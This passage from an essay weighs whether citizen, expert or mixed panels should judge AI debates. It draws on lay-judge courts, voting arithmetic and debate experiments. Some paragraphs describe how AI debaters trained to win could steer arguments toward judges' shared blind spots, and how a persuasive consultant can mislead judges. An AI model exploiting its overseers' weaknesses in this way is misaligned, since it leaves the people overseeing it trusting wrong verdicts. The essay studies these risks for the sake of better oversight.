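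David Archard disagrees in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011), arguing that philosophers build and test their theories against common-sense morality, which other people know as well as they do. There is also no obvious way to check a philosopher's record on a question like euthanasia, whereas a weather forecaster can compare her predictions with the weather. Philosophers do not agree on a moral theory either. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them in 2020, the respondents divided fairly evenly between theories based on consequences, duties and virtues.

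Philosophers may reason better than other people even though they disagree with each other, just as two skilled lawyers can disagree about a hard case and both understand it better than their clients. The more useful distinction is between skill in moral argument and authority over moral conclusions. If a philosopher points out that a debater has used "harm" in two different senses, the citizens can check this for themselves and change their minds for a good reason. But if they accept her view that liberty matters more than equality just because she is a professor, their votes add no independent judgment to hers.

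Alison Hills makes a related argument in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Someone who accepts a moral conclusion purely on another person's word may believe something true, but does not understand why it is true, and so is badly placed to explain or apply it. This matters on a panel whose citizens are supposed to contribute their own values.

#### Do philosophers resist irrelevant influences?

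Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested part of the claim to moral expertise in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, and varied the order of the cases. In one pair of cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can save them by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, or by pushing one person into its path. Many people accept the first act and reject the second, but they judge the two acts more alike when they consider the pushing case first.

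The order of the cases should not affect whether an act is right, but it influenced the philosophers' judgments about as much as those of the other two groups. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so they may have adjusted their theories to fit judgments that partly depended on the order.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a test of framing, or describing the same facts in different words. A disease threatens 600 people, and one programme has a certain outcome that can be described as 200 people saved or 400 dead. People tend to prefer this programme to a gamble when they read about lives saved, but prefer the gamble when they read about deaths. Philosophers were no less prone to this than other academics. Those who reported expertise on these problems did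 no better, and neither did those who had to wait and were encouraged to consider other descriptions of the case.

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann got a slightly more favourable result in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022). They tested ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. The ethicists had a small advantage on some of them but were not immune. All three studies used short hypothetical cases that people considered alone. None of them tested whether philosophers are better at finding the flaw in a long argument, the skill a debate panel would need most from them.

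Resistance to framing would still be valuable on such a panel, because debaters choose their own words. One AI system could say that a flight path spares 200 of 600 households from sonic booms, and the other that it exposes 400 of them. There is little reason to expect a philosopher to resist the effect of that wording much better than a retired bus driver would.

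## Would a mixed panel have more authority than experts or citizens alone?

Even if engineers or moral philosophers judged contested-value questions better than other people, they might still have no right to settle those questions for everyone else. Normative legitimacy depends on whether people have good reason to accept a decision-maker's authority, and perceived legitimacy depends on whether they do accept it. Hans and colleagues define the legitimacy of a legal institution as the support it has in the community, which is perceived legitimacy.

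A decision-maker can be accepted without deserving to be, and the reverse can also happen. A company might win wide acceptance for a panel it had secretly packed with its friends, while a fair panel might be distrusted because newspapers had mocked it. Surveys can measure acceptance, but we need an argument to establish whether a panel deserves it.

### Why knowing better is not enough

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund grants that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know them better than others, but he denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" A doctor who knows that her neighbour should stop smoking still has no right to take away his cigarettes. Estlund thinks that authority over other people needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could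 accept, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise.

In 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes. Estlund replies that the educated may share biases that nobody has identified. People could reasonably reject Mill's scheme on that ground, even if education in itself improves judgment.

A mixed panel resembles Mill's plural voting scheme in that it gives an individual expert more influence, on average, than an individual citizen. Suppose that organisers draw six citizens from 50 million adults and three experts from 3,000 acoustics engineers. Each engineer has a one in 1,000 chance of a seat, and each citizen about one in 8.3 million. Each of the nine members has one vote, but an engineer is more than 8,000 times as likely to get a seat.

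Estlund still thinks competence matters. A coin toss would treat everybody equally, but few people would want to decide a murder trial that way. He argues that a jury's verdict has authority even when it is mistaken, partly because a trial is a reasonably good way to find the truth. Experts who catch technical errors could strengthen a panel's authority in the same way. Airlines and residents can both accept an engineer's correction of a mistake about decibels. But her knowledge gives the residents no such reason to accept her values, so it does not by itself justify giving her a vote on the whole question.

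German lay judges also get authority from the law, since parliament created their office and can abolish it. Machura describes the liberal argument that a court's decision is an interference by the state and therefore needs democratic legitimacy, which citizens on the bench help to provide. A panel convened by an AI company would have no such democratic mandate, however fairly the company chose its members.

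### Aims for citizens, means for experts

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Thomas Christiano defends a division of labour in which citizens have the final say over what society should pursue, while politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve it. Citizens can choose these aims without the expertise needed to achieve them.

Taken strictly, this model does not support a mixed panel. The engineers would advise the citizens about noise and the cost of quieter aircraft, and then only the citizens would vote. A panel that followed Christiano would reserve the choice of aims for its lay members, much as Japanese law reserves questions about the meaning of the law for the professional judges.

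However, the choice of means can favour one side, just as the choice between measures of noise can. A ban on night flights and a tax on noisy aircraft might reduce noise by the same amount but burden different people.

In *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012), Christiano considers how citizens can rely on experts whose work they cannot check. Part of his answer is that knowledge overlaps. A scientist can check another scientist, a policy adviser can follow much of what the scientist says, and a politician or journalist can follow the adviser. Experts also compete, which exposes some of their mistakes. Their theories can then filter out proposals that no competent school of thought supports, leaving the others for political debate.

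On a panel, the experts could tell the citizens which claims no competent engineer would defend. This power is narrower than a vote on the whole question, but it can still decide a debate between two answers. If the experts reject the main argument for one side, the other side will probably win. The citizens have more reason to accept a rejection when engineers who have worked for airlines and engineers who have worked for residents agree on it.

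### Must everyone else defer to the panel?

Supporters of citizen panels usually claim that random selection makes a panel resemble the population, and that deliberation improves its members' opinions. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont points out that the second claim weakens the first, because members who change their minds through deliberation no longer think as the public does. Everyone else has to accept a conclusion without having taken part in the discussion that led to it. This objection applies even to a panel with no experts.

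Lafont calls it blind deference when people outside the panel accept its decision. They cannot vote its members out, and on a divisive question they cannot know whether they would have sided with its majority or its minority. A woman who cares a great deal about quiet, for example, has little reason to assume that six strangers have decided as she would have.

A small panel may not resemble the population even before it deliberates. Suppose 60% of the public would put quiet before speed and 40% the reverse. If organisers draw six citizens at random, supporters of speed will hold at least four seats in about 18% of draws, and the seats will split evenly in another 28%. With 45 citizens, as on the Brussels committees, supporters of speed would still have a majority in roughly one draw in twelve.

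Hélène Landemore defends randomly selected assemblies in *Open Democracy* (2020) and sees an equal chance of selection as a form of political equality. On a mixed panel, only the citizens' seats offer everyone that equal chance, so her defence does not extend to the experts' seats.

Outsiders also defer less blindly when they can see how the panel reached its verdict. They could read the debate, the reasons on each side and the votes of the two groups. If citizens and experts with different interests agreed, an outsider would have some evidence for the verdict that a unanimous panel of engineers could not give her. But the experts' presence also makes it harder for her to think of the panel as people like herself.

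Lafont thinks citizen panels can usefully challenge officials or public opinion and start a wider debate, as long as their conclusions do not replace everyone else's judgment. People who read a panel's verdict on an AI debate as advice can still reject it. But if a developer uses the verdict as a reward in training, the people who later ask the AI system for answers may not know that a panel met. Lafont's objection is much stronger against using verdicts in training, and adding experts to the panel does not answer it.

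### Do people trust courts more when citizens sit on them?

Hans and colleagues found that in every country, most polls show support for lay participation. That support can disappear after an unpopular verdict. Uruguay abolished its jury system, which was more than fifty years old, after a prominent businessman was acquitted in a verdict that many people thought unjustified.

Machura writes that the German public "seem in favour" of lay judges, but the surveys he cites appeared between 1972 and 1986, before reunification. He also mentions a study in which young prisoners who thought better of the lay judges at their trial tended to think the trial more just. But a prisoner who felt well treated may have thought better of everyone in the courtroom. Machura considers it unclear how much lay judges make German courts more legitimate in the public's eyes.

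Japan introduced its mixed courts partly to increase public confidence, so its surveys are more useful. *What Difference Does a Jury Make?* (Hans, 2012) reports a Supreme Court survey from 2011. The share of people who found trials and the justice system familiar rose from 9% before the reform to 68% after it, and the share who found trials understandable rose from 6% to 45%. The share who thought the outcomes were fair rose only from 46% to 47%. If respondents were recalling what they had thought before 2009, the large increases may partly reflect faulty memory.

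In a survey apparently from 2014, the Supreme Court of Japan asked what had changed since citizens joined the bench. A majority, 53.0%, agreed that outcomes now reflected the public's sense of things more easily. But only 37.9% thought trials had become more trustworthy, and 28.9% found the results more convincing. On each of these two points, about half or more neither agreed nor disagreed. Many people had noticed the citizens' presence but did not trust the court more because of it. Confidence in the Japanese courts was already high, which left less room for it to rise.

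The same pattern might not appear where the professionals are less trusted. Córdoba, Argentina, introduced mixed courts amid distrust of the justice system. *Juries, Lay Judges, and Mixed Courts* (Kutnjak Ivković, Diamond and colleagues) reports a modest rise in perceived legitimacy there between surveys in 1993 and 2011, but other changes over those eighteen years could explain it.

Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the courts, found that 70.7% of the public trusted citizen judges and 59.8% trusted professional judges, according to 聯合新聞網's *國民法官案件 「轉軌」由職業法官審結比率逐年攀升* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The report also says that 79% thought citizen judges' verdicts fitted social expectations better. Citizen judges in Taiwan always sit with professionals, so these answers may show that people trust someone like themselves more than a judge, rather than that they prefer a mixed panel to a panel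 of citizens alone.

Despite the public's trust, Taiwanese courts can move an eligible case from citizen judges to professional judges if, for example, it is too complicated. They did so in nearly 14% of cases in 2023 and over 42% in 2025. According to one judge, some courts treat a case as complicated merely because the defendant is a foreigner who needs an interpreter. A debate panel could be bypassed in the same way if the developer or the experts decided which debates were too technical for it.

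### How little the public hears from lay judges

People who serve often come to think better of the courts. Hans cites a study of more than 8,000 American jurors in which 63% viewed jury service more favourably afterwards, and a Korean court survey in which the same percentage had become more positive. In Japan, 97.4% of those who served in the 2025 fiscal year called it a good or very good experience, according to the Supreme Court of Japan.

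If former members described their service to friends and colleagues, the effect could spread to people who had never served. Machura found no such process in Germany, where many lay judges avoid talking about their time in court, partly because sensational press reports have prejudiced their listeners. Former saiban-in are more visible. According to Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues, some have formed associations and joined debates about the death penalty and the recording of interrogations. But fewer than 136,000 people, including substitutes, had served by the end of 2025, or slightly more than one in a thousand Japanese voters.

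Most of the people whom Japanese courts select never reach the bench. Provisional statistics in the Supreme Court of Japan's *裁判員裁判の実施状況について* give these figures:

| | 2009 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of selected candidates whom the courts excused | 53.1% | 67.6% |
| Share of summoned candidates who attended | 83.9% | 67.1% |

The 2009 figure for excused candidates also includes some people who were ineligible or could not be reached, so the true increase was probably larger. In 2025, the courts selected 97,958 candidates and excused 66,260 of them. Only 21,598 attended, and 4,685 became saiban-in.

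Attendance is even lower in Taiwan, where 47.6% of the candidates due to appear in 2025 did so, according to 聯合新聞網's *國民法官去年審結91案 候選國民法官到場率47.6％* (2026). The Taiwanese count excludes people who never received the notice, while the Japanese one includes them, so the real gap is probably wider.

A refusal to serve does not necessarily show distrust. Of the 49,146 people on the 2025 list who claimed one of the standard grounds for being excused, 72.4% were aged seventy or over and 22.6% were seriously ill or injured, according to the Supreme Court of Japan's *調査票回答結果*. Reluctance matters too. The Los Angeles Times' *In Japan, many now hope to dodge jury duty* reported that 79.2% of respondents to a Yomiuri Shimbun poll in April 2009 did not want to serve.

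A review of the system's first ten years, summarised in *裁判員制度施行10年* (2019), attributed the increase in refusals to longer trials, an ageing population and declining public interest. In trials where the accused disputed the charge, the average time from the first hearing to the judgment rose from 6.6 days in 2010 to 20.4 days in 2025. An AI debate that members could read and discuss in an afternoon would be far less of a burden.

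Refusals weaken the claim that a randomly selected panel represents the public. Suppose half the population trusts experts and half does not, and courts excuse 60% of the first group and 75% of the second. The overall rate would be 67.5%, almost exactly Japan's, but people who distrust experts would make up only 38% of those remaining. Organisers could correct an imbalance in age or sex because they can observe those traits, but they might not know about this one.

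### What experiments say about citizen and expert panels

Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Gilljam and Mikael Persson compared ways of making a decision in *Which Decision-Making Arrangements Generate the Strongest Legitimacy Beliefs?* (2012). In a field experiment with Swedish school classes, they found that personal involvement did the most to make pupils regard a decision as legitimate. A panel can personally involve only its few members, so this result is not evidence that other people will accept the panel's verdicts.

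Outsiders' acceptance of a panel depends heavily on whether they expect to like the result. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues surveyed people in fifteen Western European countries for *Public Support for Deliberative Citizens' Assemblies Selected through Sortition* (2023). Support for these assemblies was strongest among people with less education, little confidence in their own political competence and hostility towards elites. Support also depended on which policy respondents expected an assembly to choose.

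*Parliament, People or Technocrats?* (2022), by Liam Beiser-McGrath and colleagues, reports survey experiments in Germany, Switzerland and the United States on whom people want to make policy. Respondents' preferences depended on how close their own opinions were to those of the experts and of the public. Someone may therefore favour an expert panel on aircraft noise only because he agrees with the engineers, and prefer a citizen panel on a question where he disagrees with the experts. A mixed panel might partly satisfy both kinds of people, or it might give each of them panel members to blame for decisions they dislike.

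No published experiment appears to compare acceptance of a panel of citizens and experts voting together with acceptance of a panel of either group alone. The closest evidence on combining groups is *Sortition, Its Advocates and Its Critics* (2022), in which Vincent Jacquet, Christoph Niessen and Min Reuchamps found that members of parliament in Belgium mostly opposed giving randomly selected citizens more than an advisory role, though those on the left tended to favour assemblies that mixed citizens with elected members.

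### When citizens speak but experts decide

The hardest case is a panel whose citizens join every discussion but whose experts in effect choose the verdict. Research on mixed courts suggests this could happen even if all members had equal votes. Psychologists have studied a simpler version, in which people can give an opinion on a decision that somebody else makes.

Robert Folger called this opportunity "voice" in *Distributive and Procedural Justice* (1977). In his experiment, participants worked for pay that another person divided unfairly, and only some could tell that person what they thought of the division. In later work, Folger and colleagues described a "fair process effect", in which people are more satisfied with a poor result if they have had a say. They also found that voice could fail to increase satisfaction, and even increase resentment, when people learned that others like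 them thought the result unfair.

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people think a procedure is fairer when they can give their opinion, even if it cannot change the decision. They gave 179 students a task with a target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to affect it, and others not at all. Students who spoke too late still thought the procedure fairer than those who had no chance to speak, but those who spoke beforehand thought it fairest.

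People therefore seem to value being heard for its own sake, but they also value a chance to influence the decision. Citizens who knew the experts would decide might be in a similar position to the students who spoke too late. If they wrongly believed their opinions could change the verdict, they might be as satisfied as the students who spoke in time. An organiser who cared only about acceptance would then have a reason to hide the experts' control from them.

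These experiments measured the reactions of the people who spoke. Most people affected by a panel's verdict would have no voice, except in the sense that citizens like them sat on the panel. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere studied such outsiders in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), a survey experiment with about 3,100 people in Belgium. Compared with a decision by elected representatives alone, consulting a citizen panel increased political support if the government adopted the panel's recommendations in full, but reduced it if the government did not adopt them.

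In the Belgian experiment, respondents could see that the government had ignored the citizens. On a mixed panel, experts might persuade or pressure the citizens in private, and the public would see only a joint verdict. A mixed panel could therefore be accepted where an advisory panel would not be, merely because its disagreements were harder to see.

Some of that acceptance might still be deserved. Listening to people shows them respect, and citizens don't lose power when good reasons persuade them. Experts who need the citizens' votes may also moderate their proposals in advance, so citizens can have influence that no one observes. But none of this justifies trust that rests on a false belief about who decided. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein used the term "tokenism" for arrangements that let citizens speak or sit on a board without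 assuring them any influence.

One test of a panel's authority is whether people would still accept its verdicts if they knew how its members reached them. Córdoba's courts might not have fully passed this test, because some lay members told interviewers that the professional judges had pressured them. In 2017, the province's highest court specified that the citizens should first deliberate by themselves.

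## Would lay members make an expert panel judge AI debates better?

A legitimate panel can still pick the wrong debater. It is easiest to work out whether lay members would make an expert panel more accurate for questions with a right answer, because a member's reliability is then the share of questions she gets right.

In the late eighteenth century, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters err independently and each is right more often than not, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If each voter is instead slightly worse than a coin toss, the majority of a large crowd is almost certain to be wrong. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, point out that this near-certainty has little practical use for a small group. With nine members, we have to count the combinations.

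### Nine votes on a question of fact

Suppose three engineers judge AI debates about technical facts, each picks the right answer 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

Six citizens now join the engineers. Each citizen is right 60% of the time, and everybody has one vote. The panel's accuracy falls to 86.0%. The citizens do better than chance, and six of them voting alone would be right 68.3% of the time, with a coin flip settling ties. But they hold two-thirds of the votes, so they sometimes outvote engineers who are right. Even when all three engineers are right, they lose if five or six citizens are wrong, which happens about 4% of the time.

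The panel does better if more reliable members have more weight. For independent voters, the most accurate rule weights each vote by the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the member's chance of being right. An engineer's weight is log 4 ≈ 1.39 and a citizen's is log 1.5 ≈ 0.41, so one engineer counts for about 3.4 citizens. The panel's accuracy rises to 90.3%, slightly higher than that of the engineers alone.

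Under these weights, the six citizens can change the result only when the engineers split two to one and at least five citizens side with the dissenter. Recruiting six citizens is a lot of work for a gain of less than one percentage point.

Organisers would seldom know these reliabilities, and Abramowitz and colleagues call it highly unrealistic to assume exact knowledge of them. But one of their examples suggests that rough estimates can be enough. In it, five reviewers are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. A simple majority is right 82% of the time. The best possible rule is to let the strongest reviewer decide alone, which is right 90% of the time. A chair who is right only 60% of the time can weight the reviewers by how often they would agree with her, and the result is still right 89.8% of the time.

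### When the experts share an error

Engineers who took the same courses and read the same journals will not make mistakes independently. Doctors, for example, mostly thought for much of the twentieth century that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium caused most of them. Before then, a panel of three doctors would have been little better than one on that question.

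Suppose that on some questions each expert is right only 20% of the time. A majority of three experts is then right 10.4% of the time. If each citizen is still right 60% of the time, the equal-vote panel is right 41.5% of the time. The table compares several panels on both kinds of question. The third row uses the weights that suit ordinary questions, because nobody knows in advance which questions will mislead the experts.

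| Panel | Ordinary questions | Questions on which experts share an error |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| Three experts and six citizens, equal votes | 86.0% | 41.5% |
| The same nine, votes weighted by log-odds | 90.3% | 19.0% |
| The same nine, equal votes, but each citizen copies the expert majority half the time | 89.6% | 13.5% |

With equal votes, adding citizens makes the panel 3.6 points worse on ordinary questions and 31.1 points better on questions affected by shared errors. The mixed panel therefore does better overall than the experts alone once shared errors affect more than about 10% of questions (3.6 ÷ 34.7). At that threshold, the correlation between two experts' errors is about 0.17, so citizens can help even when experts' errors are only weakly correlated. The weighted panel beats the experts on both kinds of question, but it does worse overall than equal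 votes once shared errors affect more than about 16% of questions.

In the last row, citizens defer to the experts, as lay members often do in mixed courts. Each citizen adopts the experts' majority view half the time and otherwise decides independently, and the panel performs almost exactly like the experts alone. The citizens' votes still count equally, but they no longer add much independent information.

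Citizens may share the experts' error. Many patients in 1980 would also have blamed stress for their ulcers, because their doctors had told them so. If citizens are right only 40% of the time on the misleading questions, the equal-vote panel gets only 14.0% of them right, and mixing improves overall accuracy only when misleading questions outnumber ordinary ones. Most people get their technical beliefs from experts, directly or indirectly, so this assumption is at least as realistic as the favourable one. The debate might help citizens if one AI system presents the evidence for the bacterium, because they have no professional reputation invested in the old theory.

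### No reliability without a right answer

A contested-value question has no answer key, so a member's vote has no log-odds and a panel has no accuracy to raise or lower.

An organiser, like the chair in the example with five reviewers, might try to estimate reliability from agreement. On a factual question this can work, because people who often agree with a fairly reliable chair are probably reliable themselves. On a value question, it would give more weight to people who share the chair's values.

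Three engineers who all prefer speed to quiet share a preference, not an error. Citizens with other preferences could change the verdict, and there may be good democratic reasons to let them, but they would not be correcting a mistake. The arithmetic applies only to the factual claims in such a debate, such as how loud a sonic boom is indoors.

### Debaters can look for the errors that judges share

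The 10% threshold assumes that misleading questions turn up at a fixed rate. But AI debaters choose which claims the judge assesses, and training rewards them for winning. Engineers might have a blind spot that affects only 1% of technical questions, but a debater defending a false answer could learn to steer the argument to those questions every time.

A post by UK AISI on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes how a judge with an excellent record in ordinary life could be wrong most of the time in debates. Suppose people answer only a small fraction of ordinary questions wrongly. Trained debaters may ask them very different questions, most of which could be the kind they get wrong.

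The post proposes a partial remedy. One debater tries to prove a claim and the other tries to refute it. The second debater may replace some of the human answers on which the claim depends, for up to a fraction ε of questions. The claim then wins only if its argument would survive that many human errors. But the protection depends on which set of questions the fraction is counted over, and the post concedes that researchers may not know what the ordinary set looks like. A reader also asked how anyone could estimate ε for questions whose answers nobody can check.

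In a talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) suggested using juries of human judges. A debater that exploits one juror's unusual weakness, such as a weakness for arguments with precise numbers, wins only that juror's vote. But if the whole jury shares the weakness, the same trick wins every vote, and the unanimous verdict looks more trustworthy than a single judge's would. Voudouris therefore expects juries to help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, and warns that combining their votes can otherwise amplify the error.

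The correlation between judges' errors can matter much more than the number of judges. K equally reliable judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ are worth about K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges. This follows from the variance formula in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges. Nine judges are worth about two independent ones at a correlation of 0.44, and barely more than one at 0.95.

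Panels of AI judges often have correlations this high. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 for juries of a single Qwen3 model on one benchmark, and finds that mixing model families did not make the errors independent. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the best judge did better than the panel because weaker judges with similar errors diluted its vote.

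No one seems to have made a comparable measurement for people judging AI debates. An engineer and a bus driver probably differ more in what they have learned than two language models trained on much of the same text. If so, a citizen could add more independence to a panel of engineers than another engineer would. This is the best argument that lay members would make a panel more accurate. It requires citizens to judge better than the experts only on the questions that mislead the experts.

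### How well do people judge debates alone?

In experiments, non-experts have been right about 58% to 84% of the time after a debate, depending heavily on the task and on how much they could see.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) obtained the highest figure in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Nineteen people at New York University, including twelve members of its debating team, argued and judged hard questions about science fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In 46% of the debates judged wrongly, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate before anyone could answer her final reasoning.

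When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) then showed that AI debaters could help on this kind of task, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But a judge who cannot read the story depends on the debaters for every fact, while an engineer on a panel about aircraft noise would already know many of the relevant facts.

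The judges also had no prior opinions about these stories, whereas people often have strong ones about public questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The mainstream and sceptical groups both gained about seven points from debate, so scepticism did not stop people from learning from it.

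Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0% among mainstream judges but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. When the consultant argued against a correct answer, only 39.5% of mainstream judges kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. The subgroups are small, but one possible explanation is that people who usually trust scientific authorities also trust an adviser who sounds like one. If so, the citizens who respect expertise most could be the easiest for a mistaken expert to mislead during private deliberation.

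Participants judged alone, so the experiment cannot show whether a group containing both mainstream judges and sceptics would have corrected its members' mistakes.

### What groups of judges add

Carro and colleagues did test groups. They recruited non-experts online, kept 507 responses after quality checks, and chose subjects that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules. Before the debate, they also asked each participant about a general belief, such as whether anyone had ever developed an aircraft that could reliably fly at supersonic speed.

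Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 38 chose the right statement before the debate and 53 did afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than it did after a debate.

| Procedure | Right before the debate or consultancy | Right afterwards | Right after deliberation |
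|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Deliberation among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person deliberating with two AI judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

#### Voting

Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy, but no group really voted this way. Carro and colleagues took people who had judged the same debate in three of their experiments, put them into 72 groups of three, and calculated how each group would have voted. The weighted vote was right in 47 groups, only two more than the simple majority.

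The large gains under voting measure how much a group's vote improved after the debate, not the advantage of groups over individuals. A majority vote amplifies any departure from 50%. For three independent voters near 50%, each extra point of individual accuracy adds about 1.5 points to the group's accuracy. The individuals in these groups gained 13 points on average, so this effect alone would produce a group gain of about 19 points, almost exactly the observed one. The groups' final accuracy of 62.5% is no better than the 63.0% that individuals reached in the deliberation experiment before they talked to each other.

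Debate only partly corrected errors that most of a group shared. In half of the 72 groups, most members had started with the wrong general belief. Debate raised these groups' accuracy under a simple majority vote from 19.4% to 41.7%. The groups whose majority had the right belief reached 83.3%.

#### Deliberation

In another experiment, 127 people discussed a debate in small online groups. Before the discussion, 80 had the right answer. Afterwards 79 did, because seven had abandoned it and six had adopted it. A neutral coordinator encouraged everybody to take part, so an overbearing chair is unlikely to explain why the groups didn't improve. However, the discussions lasted only three to ten minutes, much less than a court would take.

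Confidence rose during the discussion anyway, from 66 to 71. Weighting votes by confidence might therefore work better if members state their confidence before the discussion. In the single-judge and deliberation experiments combined, judgments with a confidence of at least 85 after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgments reached that level.

This method could fail badly with experts who share an error, because they may feel most certain when they are wrong. When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges a false background belief in their instructions, some were more confident in wrong answers that fitted the belief than in right answers that contradicted it.

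#### Uniform and diverse panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges deliberate. In three-judge panels made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

In uniform panels of seven, this conformity led minority judges with a true background belief to give up the right answer in 16.5% of cases, but led those with a false belief to adopt it in only 8.6%. In panels of different models with different personal backgrounds, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Deliberation raised the accuracy of these diverse panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while accuracy in the uniform panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Panels of seven were not reliably more accurate than panels of three.

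These results fit what Voudouris said about correlated errors, but they do not show which kind of diversity helped, because the models and the personal backgrounds changed together. They also do not test the main difficulty of a mixed panel, deference to the professional members' status, because none of the AI judges was officially the expert.

### Do the debaters already supply the expertise?

A critic of mixed panels could say that the experts are unnecessary. An AI system that needs this kind of oversight may know more acoustics than any engineer on the panel. If one debater misuses the decibel scale, the other can expose the mistake in words citizens understand. Citizens could then judge without experts, who might dominate them.

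The experiments give this objection some support, since non-experts learned a lot from debaters who knew more than they did. But in the study by Carro and colleagues, 39 of the 92 people who judged alone chose the wrong statement after reading a debate in which one side had defended the right one. In the debate about supersonic flight, one AI system pointed out that Concorde carried passengers, and the other later argued that a government cannot ban something that does not functionally exist. A citizen who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which system to believe, while an aviation historian would have known at once.

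The historian might also have objected to the side that was supposed to be right. It said the American ban of 1973 had constrained a functioning market, but also that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have subject experts check them. An expert judge can notice a problem that both debaters have missed or have no incentive to mention. This could be especially valuable when the debaters are copies of the same model, as they were here, because they may miss the same problems.

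#### Can the judge check what the debaters claim?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues studied when a weaker judge benefits from a stronger AI's criticism. One AI system proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairs of debater and judge models tested, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

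In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two. In one of those pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% of them when a critic took part.

These two conditions have opposite implications for experts. The need for checking is a reason to include engineers, because they can rework a noise calculation, while most citizens can only choose whom to believe. But the critic must also know something that the judge does not, so a panel learns less from the debate the closer its knowledge is to the debaters'. Experts might therefore gain less from debate than citizens do and still reach better verdicts.

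Elasky and colleagues also found that critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions, so an AI opponent cannot be relied on to notice every error. Later rebuttals hardly affected the verdict. In the successful pairs, judges who read the whole debate agreed with judges who read only the opening statements 94% to 99% of the time. If people behave similarly, further argument may not help a lay member who misses the decisive point at first. However, all the judges were AI models, and the tasks had answers a computer could check. Elasky and colleagues present the extension to less clear-cut questions as a hypothesis.

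#### How large should the gap be?

An earlier study by Kenton and colleagues, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), suggested that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern among AI judges without instilled beliefs. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of all three small open models they tested.

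The human judges fit this pattern less well, since they were presumably the furthest behind the debaters but still gained 16 points. Those who were less confident at the start improved by about four points more than the others, although this could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not vary the gap directly and call their interpretation tentative. We cannot tell from these results how much an acoustics engineer would gain from a debate between AI systems that both know more acoustics than she does.

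The objection becomes stronger as AI systems improve, because experts will have fewer facts to add. They could still check a calculation or recognise a misleading measure, and their mistakes may differ from those of the AI systems. But they could point out mistakes without having a vote.

### The missing comparison

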